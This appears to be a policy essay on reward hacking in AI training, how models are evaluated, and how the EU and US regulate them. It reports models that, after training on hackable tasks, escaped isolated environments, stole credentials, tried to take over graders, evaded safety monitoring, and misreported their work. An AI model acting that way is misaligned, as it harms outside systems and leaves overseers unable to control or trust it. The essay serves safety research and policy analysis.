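Suppose that passing earns 1, failing earns 0 and cheating always passes. On a sound task that honest work solves 90% of the time, the advantage of cheating, R_c − R_h, is 0.1. On an impossible task it is 1, so training pushes the model towards cheating ten times as strongly. Stopping to report the problem earns 0, the same as trying honestly and failing. The push is also weak while cheating is rare and grows until cheating makes up half of all attempts, so a few bad tasks could look harmless early in a run.

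Training a model to have good values may not stop it from learning to hack rewards. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, still learned to do so after first being trained to have a particular character. Larger models with more thorough training might do better.

### Hacker-Opus

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's production environments that they knew to be hackable. (An environment is a task together with its tools, files and grader.) They call the resulting model Hacker-Opus and consider it a plausible proxy for what a real training run might produce if Anthropic had not put significant effort into preventing reward hacking.

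The researchers then put the model in simulations of recent incidents. In one based on the Hugging Face break-in, it escaped its isolated environment, stole credentials and tried to take control of the grader. In another, it attacked outside systems even after describing them as real. It also gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. The starting checkpoint, which had not yet been trained on the hackable tasks, never made an unauthorised attack.

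But Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests with no clear grader, or where no misbehaviour would earn a high reward. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or cared about reward beyond the current task. They say it is very hard to tell from normal behavioural tests that the model is misaligned.

The comparison with the starting checkpoint makes it likely that the further training caused the attacks. It is weaker evidence that the hackable tasks were the cause, because the starting checkpoint had also had less reinforcement learning overall. A model trained for just as long on sound tasks would be a better comparison. The experiment also used tasks chosen for their faults, so it does not show how many bad tasks in an ordinary mixture would be enough to cause attacks. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible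 risk factor behind the recent incidents.

A study of OpenAI's o3 suggests that a milder tendency can develop without anyone choosing bad tasks. According to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, the researchers trained checkpoints of o3 on invented documents to change what the checkpoints believed the grader rewarded. They made this conflict with what users or developers wanted and measured whose preference each checkpoint followed. The checkpoints came from a run meant to improve the model's abilities, without safety training. They often followed the grader's preference, and this tendency grew as the run went on.

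The list of 80 environments was not enough to predict how far the misbehaviour would spread. Training on insecure code had produced emergent misalignment on unrelated questions. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, reported in The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to consider harmful goals. Hacker-Opus, by contrast, misbehaved mostly on graded work, which makes it less dangerous to most users but harder to detect.

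### Whether a sample of real use would catch it

An evaluator who gave Hacker-Opus 10,000 ordinary requests for recipes, letters and travel advice would probably find little wrong with it. But a reviewer of its training tasks would have found graders that a model could cheat, and could have reported them before anyone used Hacker-Opus.

A defender of outcome-based evaluation can reply that real use includes graded work. Programmers ask agents to make a set of tests pass, and companies score several models before they choose one. A representative sample would contain these tasks in the right proportion.

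This reply is correct as far as it goes. Suppose that 5% of all tasks have a visible grader, that the model cannot honestly complete 10% of those, and that it does something seriously harmful in 2% of the cases where it is stuck. The overall rate is:

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 1 in 10,000

A sample of 30,000 tasks would have about a 95% chance of including at least one such case, by the rule of three. OpenAI's forecasts used far more conversations than that, but its main sample left out Codex. Programming agents are much more likely than chatbots to be given a task with an automatic grader, and their work is also harder to replay.

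Knowing about the training tasks makes the search much shorter, because an evaluator who suspects reward hacking can test the model only on graded tasks that it cannot honestly complete. With the same figures, 150 of these tasks would give the same 95% chance.

Product safeguards can make harmful cases even rarer in a representative sample. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall by more than a factor of 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt. If the harmful cases in the example became 100 times rarer, the sample would have to grow from 30,000 tasks to 3 million. A low rate would be accurate for the product, but it would mislead anyone who planned to run the same model without those safeguards, as OpenAI did in July.

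The reply also assumes that the model is in real use, so that there is something to sample. The calculator hacking in ChatGPT appeared in ordinary conversations, so a large enough sample could reveal it. The research model behind the Hugging Face incident had no public users and caused the damage during an internal test. Evaluators could have replayed conversations from an earlier product, but those are very unlikely to have included hundreds of agents stuck on impossible hacking tasks.

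### Pauses and changes to training

OpenAI slowed its training in response to the incident and to early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to look for evidence of alignment.

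On 20 September another model in training got around its network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, but said it had made this decision independently of any safety incident.

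A pause does not by itself repair a faulty grader. OpenAI says it is making wider use of graders that assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. They reward the model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Suppose a grader catches a share d of cheats and scores them zero, and gives credit m for an honest report that the task is impossible. Compared with reporting, cheating still pays on average if:

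1 − d > m

If a model gets no credit for reporting that a task is broken, cheating is still more rewarding than honesty even when the grader catches 95% of cheats. With a credit of 0.5, the grader needs to catch only just over half of them to make honesty more rewarding. But a model might then learn to call difficult tasks impossible, so the grader also has to distinguish those from tasks that are really broken.

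OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions during training and testing. It estimates that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may overstate how well the system would detect future incidents, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with the July incident in mind. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

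Such monitoring combines the two kinds of evidence, because it examines a model's behaviour during training, where that behaviour can show that a task or grader is faulty. Developers still have to act on the findings. One OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in July did not know how significant this was.

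Records can also be too large to search reliably. Anthropic searched its own transcripts for incidents in which its models had reached the internet, but its first search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning.

### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would amount to a safety case, like the one Waymo prepares before it releases new software. OpenAI describes this as an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. One difficulty is that new behaviour can emerge as models become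 more capable. A developer writing a safety case before a run has to argue about a model that the run has not yet produced, so it cannot test the finished product against the case as a carmaker can.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the accompanying guidelines, both people and AI agents should review training datasets, and graders should penalise attempts to hack the environment. Developers should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds for blocking a run. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because training could then teach the model to keep incriminating thoughts out of it, leaving monitors with less evidence.

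According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. The people responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. A developer should be able to trace every later use of a model that turns out to be misaligned, such as generating data or grading other models. This would help with subliminal learning, which an inspector cannot detect just by reading the data.

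These are management-based rules, and the managers who apply them work for the company that wants the run to continue, so they may be unwilling to use their veto. In his commentary *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi doubts whether the proposal would be enough but considers it far ahead of current practice if OpenAI implements it fully. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. A model now also needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

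The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, so a developer that followed them would still have to test the trained model. In September OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour in internal tests. According to Zvi, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and it sometimes acted without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning.

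## What the EU AI Act asks about training and about behaviour

The guidelines that OpenAI proposed for training runs are voluntary. The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many different tasks. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with a transitional period for models already on the market, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

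Every provider must document its models. Providers of models with systemic risk, meaning models that could cause large-scale harm across the EU, have further duties. The table sorts the main duties by the kind of evidence they produce.

| Duty | Models covered | Evidence about | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | All | Mainly training | Authorities, on request |
| Summary of training content | All | Training | The public |
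| Notification of systemic risk | Systemic risk | Training, through computing power | The Commission |
| Evaluation and adversarial testing | Systemic risk | Behaviour in tests | The provider and the AI Office |
| Serious-incident reports | Systemic risk | Harmful behaviour that someone noticed | The AI Office and national authorities |
| Safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice | Systemic risk | Management | Mainly the AI Office |

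### Training records and computing power

The technical documentation describes how the provider designed and trained the model, including where the data came from. A regulator who read it might notice that the data left out a group of people or included insecure code. The regulator would be less likely to spot a grader that a model could cheat, because finding one usually requires running the training tasks and checking what earns a reward. Companies that build products on the model receive information about its capabilities and limits.

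The public sees only the summary of training content. It lists the main data collections and explains the other sources, according to IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, a notice from Malta's data protection regulator. The summary helps copyright holders find out whether a company used their work, but it is of little help in predicting a model's behaviour. For example, it might include the number lists that gave a model a preference for wolves as AI-generated data, but it would not include the instruction to love wolves.

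Computing power determines which models face closer scrutiny. The Commission's guidelines count a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* reports. Above 10^25, a hundred times as many, the Act presumes systemic risk. A common approximation for the main stage of training is:

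C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Training the same model on 17 trillion tokens would exceed it.

This number does not measure what the model learned. If Anthropic had trained Hacker-Opus for just as long on sound tasks, the training would have used about the same amount of computing power. Wang and colleagues argue that regulators favour such technical measures because they are easy to define, but that the measures are poor proxies for harms that depend on how people use a model. The same model can write children's stories and screen job applicants, and Wang and colleagues would regulate those uses and their effects instead.

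The Act uses computing power to select models for testing, not to measure danger, and larger training runs do tend to produce more capable models, so this criticism is not decisive. The European Commission notes that a model can also count as posing systemic risk because of its impact on the EU market, so a small model is not automatically exempt.

### Tests and incident reports

The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (red-teaming). Adversarial testing can reveal a dangerous ability before anyone misuses it. Unlike OpenAI's simulations of deployment, however, it cannot estimate how often ordinary users will encounter a fault.

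Serious-incident reports come closer to measuring deployed behaviour, but they share a defect with American crash reports for driverless cars, which record crashes but not miles driven. If one company files ten reports and another files two, the regulator can't tell whose model is safer without also knowing how much each model was used and how hard each company looked for incidents.

A provider can also fail to report. In May 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the report the Act required. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Portuguese journalists in November that her staff had received incident reports but had no overall picture. She said companies sometimes do not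 know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

### The Code of Practice

The Act states these duties in general terms. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025, gives providers a more detailed way to show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it.

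The safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. A signatory writes a framework that describes how it will identify risks, which risks it will accept and who is responsible for them. Before releasing a model, it sends the AI Office a report on how it applied the framework. It also commits to reassess the risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards if the risks are no longer acceptable. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, this is management-based regulation. Such regulation can reveal that a company has no plan or breaks its own rules, but it cannot guarantee that the company's model is safe.

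Virkkunen has described testing by outside experts as an obligation for very capable models. The Act allows internal testing, but signatories to the Code commit, with exceptions, to using outside evaluators. Who does the testing makes a big difference to the value of the evidence. In an open letter that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three European organisations complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results independently.

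### Monitoring of high-risk systems

The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, assesses credit or forms part of a medical device. Before selling these systems, providers must meet requirements on training data and accuracy. After sale, they must systematically collect evidence about the systems in use (post-market monitoring) and report serious incidents. Organisations that use the systems must also monitor them.

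This duty is the closest the Act comes to requiring that systems be judged by their deployed behaviour. If it had applied to Epic's sepsis model, the company would have had to collect evidence of how the model performed in hospitals after release, and the gap between 0.63 and the published figures might have emerged sooner. The duty is less useful where users cannot observe the outcome, such as whether an applicant who was refused a loan would have repaid it.

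The EU has postponed these rules. They will apply to systems for hiring, credit and other listed uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts from 2 August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could therefore go on using a hiring tool from November 2027 for years without its provider having to monitor it under the Act. Much will depend on whether retraining counts as a significant change, which is the question about batches of software again. (Driverless cars have rules of their own, including those of the United Nations.)

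### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A spokesman said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could also withdraw or recall a model, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

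The AI Office has so far mostly asked for information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received requests, including some Chinese ones. The questions covered security, external testing and monitoring after release, so the Office sought evidence about both process and behaviour. It also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers, which could bring it evidence that a provider leaves out of its own documentation. The Commission separately approached providers that had not published a summary of their training data.

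According to Euronews, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that on 6 November the Office asked both companies about the summer's incidents: how many had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had corrected. The Commission also wants to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. It does not appear to have fined a provider or restricted a model under these powers.

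Limited staff and access are part of the reason for caution. According to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express, the AI Office has about 125 employees, and the EU took months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of American export controls.

The Commission and four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator, also disagree about whether the Act covers models that are still being tested. The Commission maintains that the Act's duties apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. The four members reply that the rules do not apply to research, testing or development. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a product reaches the market. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that a model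 may fall under the Act even if its developer never releases it.

The text partly supports both sides. It excludes testing before a product goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Neither phrase describes the attack on Hugging Face well, because it began as a laboratory test and ended on another company's computers. If the exclusion applies, the Act is least useful for models that have no users, which also have no deployed behaviour to evaluate.

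### California and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. They must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Another California law requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data.

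Californians therefore get much the same mixture of evidence as Europeans, but they can read the safety framework themselves. California's definition of an incident is narrow and mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, though it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so it would not obviously qualify.

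Illinois adds a requirement for independent audits from 2028. An auditor with access to internal records could check whether a company follows its published framework. At OpenAI, such an auditor might have found that one team's observations in May had not reached the people who needed them in July. An audit that covered only paperwork would reveal much less about the models. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, place trusted outside auditors between the company's own teams and researchers with only black-box access in how much they can see; the company's teams can see everything. New York City's hiring audits under Local Law 144 show how little an audit requirement achieves when few employers publish their results and the city rarely checks.

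### Regulation of data inputs

Some critics of the Act think it should concentrate on what goes into a model. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024) was written while the EU was still negotiating the text. It objects to a requirement that the data for high-risk systems be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", because nobody can tell whether data contain errors without already knowing the truth. (The final Act requires data to be error-free and complete only "to the best extent possible".) It proposes making companies legally liable for harm, so that a company that broke the law would have to know what its inputs were and how to retrain the system.

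Their case against relying on outputs is good. A sample may contain none of the rare outputs that matter most, and reviewers who do find one may be too late to prevent the damage.

Checks on inputs would have found the insecure code that made models misaligned, and probably the hospital records that made asthma look protective. If training tasks count as inputs, a reviewer could have found the faulty graders used for Hacker-Opus. But checks on content would have missed the preference for wolves, and someone inspecting driving data would have had little chance of discovering that Waymo's update would send cars past school buses.

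The main difficulty is the lack of a theory that predicts which training data will be harmful. Only tests of the trained models showed which of the datasets with insecure code was harmful. Kretschmer and colleagues also point out that data go stale and people manipulate them to influence a model, so a dataset that was adequate at release may not stay adequate. Liability would give companies a reason to keep checking, but it compensates people only after the harm, and the EU has shelved its proposed rules on AI liability.

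### Capability tests before release

President Biden's 2023 executive order directed the government to obtain red-team test results from developers of high-risk models. The idea has since gained support among Republicans. *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (Stoica, 2026) reports that more than 60 allies of President Trump urged him in May 2026 to adopt testing and approval before release. Trump postponed an order that would have increased oversight.

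Testing before release can keep a model's faults from reaching the public. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour in internal tests. A regulator who saw the results could have stopped a less cautious company from releasing a similar model.

A model that can attack a computer may never do so. Good behaviour in a test can also mislead, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says that nobody can test a model with tools that do not yet exist.

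The Hugging Face incident happened during a capability test, so a law that required more such tests without strict rules on isolation could cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

### Continuous evaluation in use

Stoica would give most weight to behaviour after release. He compares AI with people, whom the law punishes only for crimes they commit, though everyone is capable of crime. His proposal, an AI Safety Management System, would keep pre-release testing as a baseline and add continuous, independent assessment of systems in use. Obligations would grow with a system's autonomy and reach. Companies that monitored in good faith, disclosed incidents and fixed them quickly would receive some legal protection. Stoica is executive chairman of Arena, a company that evaluates AI models, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

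The protection for disclosure addresses a problem described in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026). A company that documents its system's weaknesses gives useful information to competitors and to people who might sue it, while a competitor that stays quiet avoids that risk. The paper proposes independent certificates based on a system's results in use, including its benefits, so that buyers could reward good conduct.

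Monitoring caught Waymo's school bus fault, and continuous evaluation would probably have caught ChatGPT's calculator hacking. But the comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because one bad release can put the same mistake into thousands of cars, and no short driving test works for software as it does for people.

The cost of waiting can be estimated. Suppose a fault causes r harmful failures a day, each with a probability s of being reported, and the provider takes T days after the first report to correct it. The expected number of failures before the correction is:

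1/s + rT

Suppose a fault occurs ten times a day and each failure has a 5% chance of being reported. On average, the first report comes with the twentieth failure. Waymo's correction reached its cars 44 to 56 days after the first known incident, so assume a fix takes 50 days from the first report. The fault then causes 20 + 500 = 520 failures. Perfect reporting would prevent only 19 of them, whereas switching to an older version within a day of the first report would prevent 490. A regulator who relies on continuous evaluation therefore needs the power to stop a system quickly even more than a sensitive way to detect failures. Neither is enough for a fault that could kill thousands of people at once, because both work only after the first failure.

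Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If an auditor tests a system that is working properly every week at the usual 5% significance level, and the weekly results are independent, the auditor has a 93% chance of getting at least one false alarm in a year. A stricter level of 0.1% reduces this to about 5%, but the auditor then takes longer to detect a small deterioration. Vadlamani and colleagues treat auditing as a statistical problem, in which the auditor estimates the risk that a system is breaking a stated rule. People have to agree on the rule first. When journalists accused COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, of racial bias, its developer defended it using a different definition of fairness, and each side could support its claim with the data.

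### Evaluation under existing public law

*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026), a Stanford paper, argues that the United States already has much of the law it needs. It cites government purchasing rules and statutes that require federal agencies to measure their performance and gather evidence about their programmes. Instructions issued by the White House budget office in 2025 require agencies to test high-impact AI in conditions that reflect real use, assess its effects and monitor it afterwards. Agencies' contracts must allow them to do this.

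Ho and colleagues propose combining trials, pilots and routine measurement according to the risk. Under such rules, a government hospital that bought a sepsis model would have to test it in realistic conditions and keep measuring its performance, much as Michigan's researchers did on their own initiative. The rules would put the duty on the organisation that can observe the outcomes, which could meet it without knowing how the software learned.

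The approach covers only systems that agencies buy or use, so it would not have applied to OpenAI's research model, which had no customers. Ho and colleagues identify independence and money as the central difficulties. The reviewer of an agency's impact assessment works for the same agency, and officials who have promoted a system may not want to learn that it has failed. The White House can also easily change its instructions, and the 2025 version replaced the Biden administration's separate categories for AI that affects rights or safety.

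Private buyers have no such duty, but they can negotiate for the same freedom to test. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that nearly accepted a contract forbidding any "test or review" of the AI platform it was licensing. When the school objected, the company removed the restriction.
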